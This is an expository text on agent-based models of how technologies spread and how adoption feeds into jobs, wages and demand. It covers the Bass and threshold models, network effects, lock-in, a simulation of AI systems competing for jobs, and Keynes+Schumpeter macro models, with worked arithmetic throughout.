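In their automation experiment, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues set the S-curve for the spread of automation as an input. A model that is meant to show what would speed up adoption, or which firms would adopt first, has to generate the curve from the decisions of simulated firms and workers. The usual benchmark for such a model is a single equation without agents.

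### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, introduced the equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), tested it on sales of eleven products and used it to forecast sales of colour televisions. In the yearly version given by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, the number of new adopters in year t is

n(t) = [p + q × N(t−1) / M] × [M − N(t−1)]

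where M is the number of firms that will eventually adopt and N(t−1) is the number that have done so by the end of the previous year. The second bracket counts the firms still to come. The first is the probability that any one of them adopts this year. It has a constant part, p, called the coefficient of innovation, and a part that grows with the share of earlier adopters, governed by q, the coefficient of imitation.

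Over many past products, p has averaged about 0.03 and q about 0.38. With these values and 1,000 firms, 30 adopt in the first year and 40 in the second. New adoptions peak at 110 in the eighth year, when the total reaches 588, and then decline because fewer firms are left to adopt. The total therefore follows an S-shaped curve. If q is smaller than p, the curve has no S shape because new adoptions fall from the start, as ticket sales do for a blockbuster film.

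A modeller can easily turn the equation into an agent-based model by giving every firm that has not adopted a probability of p + q × (share of adopters) of adopting in each step. The same p and q give 59% adoption after eight years with yearly steps but 65% in continuous time, so a modeller who borrows published estimates should check which version produced them.

The equation treats all firms as identical and equally aware of one another. It also omits price, yet the curve fits most successful products well. Bass, Trichy Krishnan and Dipak Jain offered an explanation in *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables* (1994), where they multiplied the adoption probability by a term that depends on changes in price and advertising. If the price falls by 10% every year and each 1% fall raises the probability by 1.5%, then the probability in every year is 15% higher than it would be at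 a constant price. An ordinary Bass model with p and q each 15% higher fits exactly as well, because the two parameters then include the effect of price.

Differences between firms can also produce a high q. Suppose a machine would save firms $10,000 a year on average, with savings normally distributed and a standard deviation of $4,000. A firm buys once the machine would pay for itself within three years. The price starts at $54,000 and falls by $6,000 a year. In the first year, only the 2% of firms that would save at least $18,000 buy. Adoption then rises to 7%, 16%, 31%, 50%, 69%, 84% and 93% over the next seven years. No firm in this example imitates another, but a Bass model fits the figures closely with a q of about 0.7, which looks like strong imitation. This is another case of equifinality, and it matters in practice because helping a few pioneers will speed up adoption if firms imitate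 each other, but not if they are waiting for the price to fall.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

M, the ceiling, is the number that people most want from a diffusion model, and early data say very little about it. The logistic curve, which is the Bass model with p set to zero, shows why. If adoption is y, its ceiling K and its growth rate r, then

y(t) = K / (1 + (K / y(0) − 1) × e^(−rt))

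The table follows two technologies that both start at 5% of firms.

| Period | Ceiling 40%, growth rate 0.60 | Ceiling 90%, growth rate 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 24.5 | 29.6 |
| 5 | 29.7 | 40.9 |
| 10 | 39.3 | 83.0 |

After two periods the curves are 0.2 percentage points apart. A survey of 1,000 firms has a standard error of about one point, so detecting a gap that small would take well over 100,000 firms. The gap becomes obvious only around period 4, after the lower curve has passed its midpoint of 20%.

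Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, trace the problem to the structure of S-curves. Growth is the product of a self-reinforcing part and a damping part, and early data carry information almost entirely about the self-reinforcing part. If the damping starts only at half the ceiling, even unlimited, perfect early measurements aren't enough to estimate the ceiling. They also found that a curve fitted too early tends to put the midpoint close to the date of the forecast. A forecast published in July 2020 put total Covid-19 infections at 14 million, and by the time they wrote, the count was at least ten times that.

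Fitted S-curves tend to put the ceiling too low. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as their constraints allow. Van Den Bulte and Lilien noticed in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* that the estimated ceiling is often close to the last observed number of adopters. In their simulations with known true values, the estimated ceiling was up to 20% too low and q up to 30% too high under realistic conditions.

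Early adopters may also differ from everyone else, in which case their behaviour is a poor guide to how the rest will behave. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), for example, found that the first listed US companies to adopt ChatGPT were larger and more highly valued than average.

Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating the ceiling from a source other than sales data, for example a survey of long-term purchase intentions, and using the sales data to estimate only p and q. In an agent-based model, the ceiling depends on how many firms would ever find the technology worth having, so evidence about firms that have not adopted is useful from the start. A modeller who tunes the firms' rules until they match the first few years of total adoption has the same problem as someone fitting a logistic curve, and the extra parameters make it harder to notice.

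### Profitability and replacement

Most of the applied examples below come from *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2016), a review of 43 models that use real data to simulate how innovations spread.

The obvious starting point is a profitability test, in which the firm compares the technology's cost with its gain. It calculates either how many years it takes to recover the outlay (the payback period) or the net present value, which discounts future gains. In Sorda and colleagues' model of German biogas plants, investors build a plant whenever they have the resources and the net present value is positive.

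The rule needs data on each firm's costs, savings and required return, and the savings are the hardest to estimate. Suppose a tool costs €30,000 and saves five employees two hours a week each. At €35 an hour over 46 weeks, that is €16,100 a year, and the tool pays for itself in 1.9 years. If the firm can put only half of the saved time to use, the payback period is 3.7 years, and a firm that requires payback within three years won't buy the tool. Engineers can measure the hours saved, but hardly anyone measures the share that firms put to use, which probably varies with how well a firm is run. With generative AI, firms with more technical and managerial capacity are more likely to turn potential uses into actual ones, according to *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026).

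Modellers can instead ask people what they would pay, but people tend to be more willing to buy in a survey than in a shop. When Zhang and colleagues (a different team) based a model of the car market on survey choices, it overestimated the market share of alternative-fuel vehicles, so they had to adjust the parameters.

A profitability test also assumes that the firm is looking for new technology. Most firms consider a new machine only when the old one wears out, and a replacement rule represents this. In Faber and colleagues' model of home heating, a household checks whether it needs a new unit, then looks at the technologies it has heard of, which depend on advertising and market share, and buys the cheapest. In a British model by Lee and colleagues, a household reconsiders its heating and insulation only when it moves house or the boiler breaks down.

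If firms buy a new technology only when their old equipment needs replacing, the replacement rate limits how fast the technology spreads. If a machine lasts 15 years on average and breaks down at random, about one in 15 comes up for replacement each year. Even if every buyer chooses the new technology from the first day, only 29% will have it after five years. The modeller needs the age and typical lifetime of the existing stock, which tax or insurance records may supply. This rule underestimates the speed of adoption when the gain is large enough for firms to scrap equipment that still works, and it is of little use for software that a firm can add to the computers it already owns.

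### Thresholds

Many decisions depend on how many others have already made the same choice. An adoption threshold is the share of others who must have adopted before a given agent adopts. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, illustrated the idea with a crowd that might riot, and listed the diffusion of innovations first among its other uses.

In a group of 100 people, let each person's threshold be the number of others who must adopt first, and let the thresholds run from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 adopts, then the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 adopt. If the threshold of 1 is raised to 2, the first person still adopts, but everyone else now needs at least two earlier adopters, so the process stops there. The average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51, and the number of adopters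 falls from 100 to 1.

In general, if F(x) is the share of people with a threshold of x or less, and r(t) is the share who have adopted by step t, then

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

and adoption stops at the first point where F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people with normally distributed thresholds and a mean of 25. As long as the standard deviation is small, too few people have very low thresholds, and adoption stalls at a handful. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, the final number jumps from about 6 to nearly 100. With a standard deviation of 12, for instance, adoption ends at 4%, and with 13 it reaches everyone.

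A modeller probably could not measure thresholds that precisely. In a survey of 100 firms, an estimated standard deviation near 12.5 has a standard error of about 0.9, which is too large to distinguish a technology that will stall from one that will spread across the industry. Most modellers do not even have a survey of thresholds. In a series of farming models, Schreinemachers and colleagues based thresholds on a household survey in Uganda. For greenhouse growers in Thailand, they estimated each farmer's probability of adopting from survey data and sorted the farmers into the five groups popularised by the sociologist Everett Rogers, from innovators to laggards. For Thai litchi growers, they assigned thresholds at random because they had no suitable data.

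Even someone who knew the population perfectly could not predict with certainty what a small group drawn from it would do. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population in which every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. About 51% of these crowds end up with no participants or only one, because nobody in them has a threshold of 0 or nobody has a threshold of 1.

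Part of this fragility comes from the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, drew 100 groups of 100 people from Granovetter's normal distribution at the critical point. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. Macy and Evtushenko then let the probability of joining rise smoothly around the threshold, so that people deviated from the rule about 3% of the time, and let people drop out again. Practically every group then reached full participation within 25 steps, because someone always joined before their threshold was met, which was enough to bridge a gap in the distribution.

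Among 1,000 people, the noisy version took only about ten steps, but groups of ten remained nearly as unpredictable as before. A threshold rule with some randomness might therefore give fairly reliable results for an industry and poor ones for a single team. I would be wary of any threshold model whose reported results cover only the strict rule.

### Learning from neighbours

With a threshold rule, an agent counts adopters. With a learning rule, it changes its mind by talking to others, and the modeller has to track beliefs. A common choice is the relative agreement model, which Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues developed. Each agent has an opinion and an uncertainty, which together define a range of views that it finds acceptable. When two agents talk, the listener moves towards the speaker only if the overlap of their ranges is larger than the speaker's uncertainty. The size of the move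 is

μ × (overlap / speaker's uncertainty − 1) × (difference in opinions)

where μ sets how fast people learn. Say the owner of a firm that uses a new tool rates it 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and a neighbour rates it 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.4. Their ranges run from 0.6 to 1.0 and from 0.1 to 0.9, so they overlap by 0.3. With μ at 0.2, the neighbour's opinion rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, to 0.53, and the neighbour also becomes slightly more certain. The owner doesn't move at all, because the overlap is smaller than the neighbour's uncertainty. Confident people persuade hesitant ones, and rarely the reverse.

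Surveys can supply the initial opinions, but nobody observes μ, and modellers usually choose it to make the simulated total match the real one. A more serious problem is that neighbours resemble each other. Two nearby firms in the same trade may adopt in the same year because one learned from the other, or because both serve the same customers and received the same sales visit. Data on who adopted when can't separate these explanations unless some event affected one firm and not the other. Even very large datasets have this problem. For example, *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) cites a study in which Dahlke and colleagues fitted an epidemic-style model of AI adoption to data on more than 380,000 German, Austrian and Swiss enterprises.

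### What networks add

So far, every agent could see the whole population. In reality, people give more weight to those they know. In one of Granovetter's examples, 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined in, so a person with a threshold of 50% would not join if everyone counted equally. But this person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and counts each friend twice. The perceived share is then 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins.

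Duncan Watts extended this idea in 2002 with a model in which each agent sees only its own contacts and adopts when a given fraction of them have. *Local cascades induced global contagion* describes his classification, in which an agent is vulnerable if a single adopting contact is enough to make it adopt. With a threshold of 18%, a firm with five contacts is vulnerable because one contact is 20% of the total, but a firm with six is not, because one contact is only about 17%.

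One adopter can set off a large cascade only if the vulnerable firms are connected to each other. In a random network, early adoption grows from one round to the next by a factor of

Σ k(k − 1) × P(k) / z

where P(k) is the share of firms with k contacts, z is the average number of contacts, and the sum covers only vulnerable firms. With a threshold of 18% and an average of four contacts, the factor is 1.73, and adoption can take off. With an average of eight contacts it is 0.34, and adoption fizzles out, because most firms now have too many contacts for one adopter to sway them. More communication can therefore stop a technology from spreading. Watts also found that uneven numbers of contacts make large cascades less likely, whereas uneven thresholds make them more likely, as *Heuristic Strategies for Persuader Selection in Contagions on Complex Networks* reports.

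The best-known experiment on network structure is Centola's *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He placed 1,528 volunteers in online health communities whose networks he had designed. Some networks were clustered, meaning that a person's contacts were also each other's contacts, while others had random links, which give shorter paths between any two people. Participants learned when a contact had registered for a health forum and could then register too. In the clustered networks 54% registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and the behaviour spread four times faster, according to HealthDay. Of the participants with one contact in the forum, 15% returned to it, compared with more than 30% of those with two. This suggests that hearing about a behaviour from several people matters more for adoption than hearing about it early.

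In later simulations, a technology that people need persuading to adopt does not always spread better through close-knit groups. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, gave agents one probability of adopting when they had few adopting contacts and a higher one when they had enough. If everyone has six contacts and the process starts with three adopters, a random network exposes 14 people in the first step and a clustered network only six, though those six hear about it from more sources. Under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks did at least 5% better in only 22% of the combinations of the two probabilities. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reports a similar result. In its simulations on real networks of households in rural China, adding 10% more random links sped up adoption more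 than adding 25% more links between people with a contact in common.

Centola's result holds for the behaviour he studied, which was free, quick and a little unusual, but it is unclear whether it carries over to a firm buying equipment. Few modellers have data on a real network. Most generate one with a standard algorithm that links agents who live close together or resemble each other, and adds a few random links. The choice of network can change the model's results. Dugundji and Gulyás simulated how households in a Dutch city choose their means of transport and found that the dynamics differed dramatically depending on how they represented social influence. They did not try to validate the model.

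### Increasing returns and lock-in

Often two technologies compete, and each becomes more useful as more people use it, because suppliers improve it, workers learn it and other products connect to it. The economist W. Brian Arthur analysed this case in 1989. In a simple example, half of firms initially prefer technology A and half prefer B, each by 10 units. Each adopter adds 1 unit to the value of its chosen technology for later firms. Firms choose in random order, and each takes the technology worth more to it.

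At first, all adopters follow their own preference, and A's lead over B rises or falls by one with equal probability at each arrival. Once one technology leads by 11, even the firms that would naturally prefer the other choose the leader, so the lead can only grow and the market is locked in. Lock-in takes 121 adopters on average, and each technology wins half of the time. If each earlier adopter adds 2 units of benefit instead of 1, a lead of six is enough, and the market locks in after 36 adopters on average. If earlier adopters add no benefit, the market never locks in and ends up evenly split.

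Lock-in can also favour the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, all firms are alike. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. Each firm in turn picks A because it is worth more at the time. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 after the same number.

Economists disagree about how often markets get stuck with an inferior technology. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, rests on poor evidence that any rival was better. They added that if the loss is large, somebody can profit by organising the switch. The evidence for the role of chance is better. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) divided listeners in an online music market into separate groups and let them see what others in their group had downloaded.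 Different songs became hits in different groups.

Lock-in can make averages misleading. Over many runs of Arthur's model with different seeds, A's average share is 50%, but in almost every long run one technology ends up with nearly the whole market. The value that each additional user adds is the most important parameter and one of the hardest to measure, because a technology's popularity and quality usually rise together.

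### Decision rules in published models

Zhang and Vorobeychik sorted their 43 models by how the agents make decisions.

| Class | Models | How an agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 11 | Weighs its attitudes, social norms and opinions, which change through contact |
| Statistics-based | 10 | Follows a rule estimated from surveys or past choices |
| Economic | 8 | Seeks the lowest cost, or the highest profit or utility, with few constraints |
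| Mathematical optimisation | 6 | Solves a full planning problem, typically a farm's |
| Social influence | 5 | Responds to the behaviour of others |
| Heuristic | 3 | Uses a rule of thumb with no established theory behind it |

The categories overlap more than their labels suggest. Even in models where farmers optimise, peer influence usually enters through a threshold. Berger's 2001 model of farming in Chile, which several later teams copied, gives each household a set of equations for choosing the mix of crops and investments that maximises expected family income from its land and water. But a household calculates whether an innovation is profitable only after enough of its peers have adopted it. A profitable irrigation method can therefore go unused because no household has evaluated it. Households also affect each other physically, since water that runs off one farm's fields is available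 to others.

Rai and Robinson's 2015 model of rooftop solar panels combines more of the rules. Each simulated household has an attitude towards solar power, estimated from a survey, and a level of uncertainty about that attitude. In every step, households talk to their contacts, most of whom live nearby or resemble them, and revise their attitudes by relative agreement. A household whose attitude passes a threshold then calculates a payback period from the price of the system, the rebates and tax credit, and the savings on its electricity bill. It buys if this period is no longer than the maximum it would accept, which depends on its finances, the sunlight it gets and how much of its roof is in shade. A bigger rebate can therefore immediately persuade only households whose attitudes have already passed the threshold, so a purely financial model would overstate its effect.

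Rai and Robinson repeatedly adjusted six parameters until the simulation matched past adoption. They then checked its predictions for later years, which few of the other teams did. Zhang and Vorobeychik are more critical of heuristic models, which are easy to build and understand. There is no principled way to estimate the parameters of these models, so modellers tend to pick whatever values reproduce the observed level of adoption. A model with a wrong rule can also reproduce that level, as the falling price of the machine showed.

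Many of these models are about farmers or households, which decide once whether to adopt. A workplace technology takes at least two decisions, because the firm decides whether to provide it and the employees decide whether to use it. Suppose that 10% of firms provide a tool, mostly large ones that employ 40% of all workers, and that half of their staff use it. Adoption is then 10% in a survey of firms and 20% in a survey of workers, and a model that doesn't distinguish the two could match either figure for the wrong reason. The gap between access and use is large, at least for ChatGPT, where *How Organizations Use AI* found that adopting firms differ substantially in how many employees take part and how intensively. In a model of work, the tasks people do change through employees' use of the tool, not through access alone.

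## Linking adoption to hiring, wages and demand

Suppose 40% of an industry's employees use a new tool that saves each of them a quarter of their working time. The industry then needs 10% fewer hours to produce the same output. An adoption model can estimate that 10% reduction, but the number of jobs that remain also depends on prices, wages and spending. The modeller has to make assumptions about whatever the model does not determine, and economists call these assumptions the closure.

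The simplest way to close the model is to fix the total number of jobs in the industry. In the occupational mobility model, for example, everyone works shorter hours and automation only moves jobs between occupations.

Firms may instead pass the saving on to customers and sell more. How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If labour is the only cost, the price falls by 10%, sales rise by a factor of 0.9^(−ε), and each unit takes 0.9 times as much labour as before. That leaves

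jobs = 1,000 × 0.9^(1 − ε)

so employment falls if ε is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. When labour makes up only half of the price, the price falls by 5%, and it takes an elasticity of about 2 just to keep the 1,000 jobs.

Workers are also customers, so job losses can reduce demand. Suppose 1,000 workers produce output worth 1,000, earn 600 and spend all of it, while the other 400 of spending never changes. Firms adopt the tool, which lets 900 workers produce the same output, and leave prices alone. The first 100 job losses reduce spending by 60, so firms cut another 54 jobs, which reduces spending by 32 more, and so on. The total loss is 100 / (1 − 0.54), or 217 jobs. Firms as a group gain nothing, because their sales fall by as much as their wage bill and total profit stays at 400. If the owners spent the expected saving straight away, only the first 100 jobs would go. If they don't,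 an unemployment benefit of half the wage, paid for by government borrowing, would limit the loss to 137 jobs.

| Closure | Jobs left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Total fixed, shorter hours for everyone | 1,000 |
| Lower prices, elasticity 0.5 | 949 |
| Lower prices, elasticity 1 | 1,000 |
| Lower prices, elasticity 2 | 1,111 |
| Same prices, lost wages cut spending | 783 |
| Same prices, with unemployment benefit | 863 |

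The technology and its adoption are the same in every row. In task models the wage adjusts, so automation affects pay but never unemployment.

### AI systems as job applicants

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, October 2026) models firms that can grow when their costs fall. The model is small enough to follow rule by rule, with 300 people, 25 firms with eight positions each, and AI systems that apply for the same jobs from period 40. It treats hiring an AI system and buying AI software as the same event, filling a position at a certain cost per period.

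Wages are fixed. In each period, some jobs end, firms open or close positions, people and AI systems apply, and each firm hires the cheapest adequate applicant for each opening. If a person and an AI system cost the same, the person gets the job. Firms then replace employees with AI where that is profitable.

A matching function sets the number of applications from people at 0.6 × √(U × V), where U is the number of unemployed people and V is the number of openings. With 90 unemployed people and 40 openings, that makes 36 applications. If they land at random, about 16 openings get no human applicant. AI systems bypass the matching function. Each one without a position applies to five firms per period, and the supply of them practically never runs out.

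Fofanah's expansion rule compares what one more position would earn with what it would cost. In units where the human wage is 1, the n-th position in a firm earns

MR(n) = 1.2 × (8 / n)^(1/ε)

and the firm opens it if the probability of filling it, times the difference between MR(n) and the expected cost of the hire, exceeds 0.05. Take an elasticity of 2 and a firm that is sure to fill its vacancies. The tenth position earns 1.07 and is worth opening at a wage of 1, whereas the eleventh earns 1.02 and is not. If every hire were an AI system costing 0.7, the firm would go on to 20 positions. The simulated firms averaged 10 positions without AI and about 12.5 with it, presumably because many of their expected hires were still people. A firm closes a position after six periods of failing to fill it.

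The dismissal rule is simpler. A firm replaces an employee if an adequate AI system is available and

(wage − cost of AI) × 12 > firing cost

The 12 is the number of periods over which the firm counts the saving. If AI costs 70% of the wage, it saves 3.6, more than the standard firing cost of 2, so the firm dismisses the person. If AI costs 90% of the wage, it saves only 1.2, so the firm keeps the person.

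Fofanah ran every setting with and without AI, using the same 30 random seeds, and compared the pairs. In the main setting, with an elasticity of 2 and AI priced at 70% of the wage, AI raises unemployment by 4.1 percentage points and leaves 12 fewer people with jobs. AI ends up accounting for about a third of all employment.

| Elasticity | Rise in unemployment (points) | Positions without AI | Positions with AI |
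|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 | 245 | 291 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 250 | 312 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 263 | 349 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 277 | 367 |

At an elasticity of 8, AI's effect on unemployment is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The expansion rule would then justify up to 23 positions per firm, or 575 in all, for only 300 people, so AI largely fills jobs that nobody would have held. When Fofanah stopped firms from changing their number of positions, unemployment rose by 23.7 points, almost six times as much as in the main setting. Halving or doubling the efficiency of the matching function changed the rise only to 3.4 or 4.8 points. Better screening of human applicants lowered unemployment by about one point with or without AI, so it did not detectably change AI's effect.

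Dismissals reduce employment by more than the number of dismissed workers who stay out of work. Firms dismiss about 22 people per run, and 94% of them find work again. When Fofanah raised the firing cost until dismissals stopped, AI still reduced employment by 5 people, because it filled openings they would have taken. Allowing dismissals reduced employment by another 7, although only about 4 of the dismissed were out of work at the end. The others had found jobs, but they had competed for them with everyone else who was looking.

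Unemployment jumps by 8.3 points when AI enters. The gap narrows to 2.9 points as firms expand, then widens to 4.5 by the end. The initial jump reflects all the AI systems becoming available at once, unlike the gradual adoption in the previous section.

### Why AI at the human wage displaces more people

One would expect cheaper AI to displace more people. In Fofanah's simulations, it displaces fewer.

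| Cost of AI, as a share of the wage | Rise in unemployment (points) | Positions | Dismissals per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 312 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 7.0 | 297 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 290 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 9.2 | 277 | 0 |

When AI is sold at full price, firms have no reason to dismiss anyone, but they also have little reason to grow, so there are 35 fewer positions than with cheap AI. AI still fills openings, because an AI system immediately takes any vacancy that no person finds in one period. Without AI, that vacancy would normally still be open in the next period. Firms hire the person whenever a person and an AI system cost the same, but 28 fewer people have jobs.

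This finding depends on two assumptions, the first being that AI systems apply for jobs tirelessly. Fofanah tested this by cutting each system's applications from five per period to one, which lowered the effect at full price only from 9.2 to 8.5 points. But the test leaves most of the AI systems' advantage in place. If their supply is practically unlimited, one application each is enough to cover the openings, while people still have to go through the matching function. A stricter test would put both through the same function or limit the number of AI systems.

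The other assumption is that the wage is fixed. With 300 people and about 250 positions, at least one person in six is out of work before any AI arrives, and Fofanah's figure of about 32% unemployment after AI's entry implies a starting rate near 28%. Wages would be unlikely to stay fixed in such a market. Under the expansion rule, a wage of 0.9 instead of 1 would justify 12 positions per firm instead of 10, so falling wages would save jobs but lower workers' pay. Fofanah acknowledges that the model cannot show this effect.

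The result also depends on demand responding strongly to price. Fofanah varied the cost of AI only at an elasticity of 2. With less elastic demand, cheap AI would create fewer positions, and the usual expectation might hold. The elasticity is easy to misjudge because each simulated firm has its own demand curve and takes no customers from the other 24 when it grows. Real firms win part of their extra sales from rivals, and that part disappears if they all adopt AI together. Using elasticities measured for single firms will therefore overestimate how much a whole industry expands.

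Fofanah describes the parameters as stylised and claims to show a mechanism, not to estimate effects in real markets. The mechanism is useful because it separates lost hiring from layoffs. Counting only layoffs would miss the whole effect at full price.

### The Keynes+Schumpeter models

Fofanah's demand curves do not shift, no matter how many people lose their jobs. For lost wages to reduce sales, a model needs households that earn and spend, and usually firms that invest. Dosi, Fagiolo and Roventini (2010) built the best-known model of this kind in *Schumpeter meeting Keynes*. It started what is now called the Keynes+Schumpeter family, named after John Maynard Keynes, who traced unemployment to a lack of demand, and Joseph Schumpeter, who traced growth to innovation. In *Corrigendum to Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, Axtell and Farmer added the paper to their survey as a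 seminal work they had omitted by mistake.

The model has 50 firms that make machines, 200 that use them to make a consumer good, a fixed number of workers, and a government. Machine makers spend 4% of their past sales on research, half on inventing and half on imitating competitors. A firm that spends more is more likely to succeed, but a new design may be up to 15% better or worse than the old one. Machine makers advertise to their existing customers and to some new ones, so no buyer knows every machine on offer.

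Adoption follows a payback rule, under which a consumer-goods firm replaces a machine if the price of a new one, divided by the saving in production cost, is no more than 3. If a new machine costs 12 and saves 5, the ratio is 2.4 and the firm buys. The general wage level has no effect on this decision. Machine makers' only cost is labour, so if all wages halved, the machine would cost 6 and save 2.5, and the ratio would still be 2.4. A real firm that imports its machines or pays a foreign company for software would have a reason to wait if labour were cheap.

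After the firms have ordered machines, they hire the workers they need, sell their goods and gain or lose market share. Firms that fail make way for new ones, and the machines arrive in time for the next period. The labour market is very simple: employment is whichever is smaller, the number of workers firms want or the number there are. Consumption is

wages of the employed + benefits of the unemployed

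and households spend all of it. When firms replace workers, they therefore reduce their own customers' income. Weaker sales lead them to invest less, and machine makers, whose research budgets depend on sales, invent less.

In the standard setting, with a 10% tax and a benefit of 40% of the wage, unemployment averages 10.7% over 100 runs and the economy grows by 2.5% per period. Without taxes and benefits, unemployment averages 89% and growth almost stops. A 5% tax and a 20% benefit are enough to restore growth, with unemployment at about 20%. More generous settings leave growth unchanged but reduce unemployment further, to 5.5% when the benefit equals the full wage.

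Dosi and colleagues also made innovation easier in the economy without a government, but unemployment was still 79%. They conclude that innovation can't sustain growth and high employment unless something maintains demand. Letting wages fall when unemployment rises didn't change this result.

The team calls unemployment levels such as 89% utterly unrealistic. They arise because the model's households have no savings, owners don't consume their profits and there are no exports, so without benefits nothing stops spending from collapsing. Similarly, a benefit equal to the full wage looks ideal because the number of people willing to work never changes in the model. The direction of the effect is credible, but its size is a poor guide to a real economy.

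Faster innovation doesn't cause unemployment in this model either. Richer technological opportunities raise growth to 3.2% and leave unemployment at about 10%, while poorer ones raise unemployment to 13.6%. This is probably because wages in the model rise in line with average productivity, so workers receive their share of every improvement and spend it. Many people doubt that this will happen with AI. To study a case where workers don't share the gains, a modeller would have to weaken the link between wages and productivity.

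*Micro and macro policies in the Keynes+Schumpeter evolutionary models* (Dosi and Roventini, 2017) reviews experiments on innovation, competition, demand and the distribution of income, and again finds that innovation and demand policies reinforce each other. A later version of the model, in *Technological paradigms, labour creation and destruction in a multi-sector agent-based model* (Dosi, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), lets whole new technologies arise within the simulation, so it can create jobs as well as destroy them. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2026) examines a version with banks, in which firms switch between ways of forecasting demand. Changes in credit, policy and the structure of the economy affected the results far more than several of the changes in the forecasting rules.

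### Skills, market power and debt

Workers in the original Keynes+Schumpeter model are interchangeable, so it can't show which workers benefit from a new machine. Eurace@Unibi, which Herbert Dawid and colleagues at Bielefeld University developed out of a European research project, gives each worker general skills, which reflect education, and specific skills, which grow on the job. Specific skills grow faster for people with more education. A firm gets the full benefit of a machine only if its staff are skilled enough. If a machine allows 1.5 units per hour but the workers' specific skills support only 1.2, the firm produces 1.2. A better machine therefore takes time to reach its full productivity, and the workers who learn on it become more valuable to other employers.

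Because of this mechanism, training in one region can benefit another instead. Dawid, Philipp Harting and Michael Neugart simulated a richer and a poorer region in 2014. When workers could take jobs in either region, improving skills in the poorer region raised output in the richer one and lowered it in the poorer one, while subsidies for advanced machines in the poorer region narrowed the gap between them. When workers stayed in their own region, both policies narrowed the gap. A modeller who leaves out mobility could therefore recommend training that benefits the neighbouring region. *Distributional Effects of Technological Regime Changes* (Dawid and Hepp, 2021) uses Eurace@Unibi to study how industry concentration and wage inequality evolve once the best available technology starts to improve more often or in larger steps.

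Dawid and Neugart (2022), in *Effects of technological change and automation on industry structure and (wage-)inequality*, simulated firms that divide tasks between workers and machines. They found that the effects of automation depend on competition, in particular on how hard it is for new firms to enter the market. The arithmetic at the start of this section suggests why. If newcomers can undercut existing firms, cost savings reach customers as lower prices and sales grow. If they can't, existing firms can keep the savings as profit, so sales grow less and make up for less of the lost work. The effects also depend on differences in workers' skills and in how firms set wage offers. Bordot and Lorentz, in another agent-based model, found that the impact of automation on wage inequality and the demand for skills varies with the speed of technical change.

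Households can also delay the loss of demand by borrowing. Carvalho and Di Guilmi (2014), in *Income inequality and macroeconomic instability*, modelled the distribution of income together with household debt and total demand, using mathematical approximations to aggregate differing households. They later added labour-saving technology and simulated the result. When their income falls, households borrow to try to keep up their consumption, and the debt eventually forces them to spend less. For example, a household whose income drops from 100 to 60 and that keeps spending 90 has to borrow 30 per period. After ten periods it owes at least 300, and at 5% interest per period it must pay at least 15 per period in interest.

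In Carvalho and Di Guilmi's simulations, technological unemployment can destabilise the economy, and a larger profit share worsens the effect of inequality on growth and the business cycle. In a model without credit, spending would fall at once, but in theirs the damage may come well after the layoffs. They also found that how well policies work depends heavily on people's behaviour and on institutions, so their ranking of policies may not apply to a particular country.

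### Every payment is someone's receipt

A simulation with wages, loans and taxes can easily create money by mistake. For example, new firms in the 2010 Keynes+Schumpeter model start with cash in proportion to what existing firms hold, but nobody pays it to them. A stock-flow consistent model prevents this by recording every payment as someone else's receipt and every debt as someone else's asset. *Heterogeneous Enterprises in a Macroeconomic Agent-Based Model* (2012) describes this principle as the conservation of money.

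*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, June 2026) applies it to an economy in which robots take over routine work and AI takes over cognitive work. The model simulates 2,000 households in a country that resembles the United Kingdom and imports its AI. The AI's foreign owner charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value that cognitive work adds, or about 13% of the country's output.

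Modellers check consistency with a table of who pays whom. The invented figures below show one period in a much simpler economy than Wossnig's.

| Payment | Households | Firms | Government | Abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | +60 | −60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consumption | −58 | +58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Government purchases | 0 | +20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxes | −10 | 0 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| AI licence fee | 0 | −13 | 0 | +13 | 0 |
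| Change in money held | −8 | +5 | −10 | +13 | 0 |

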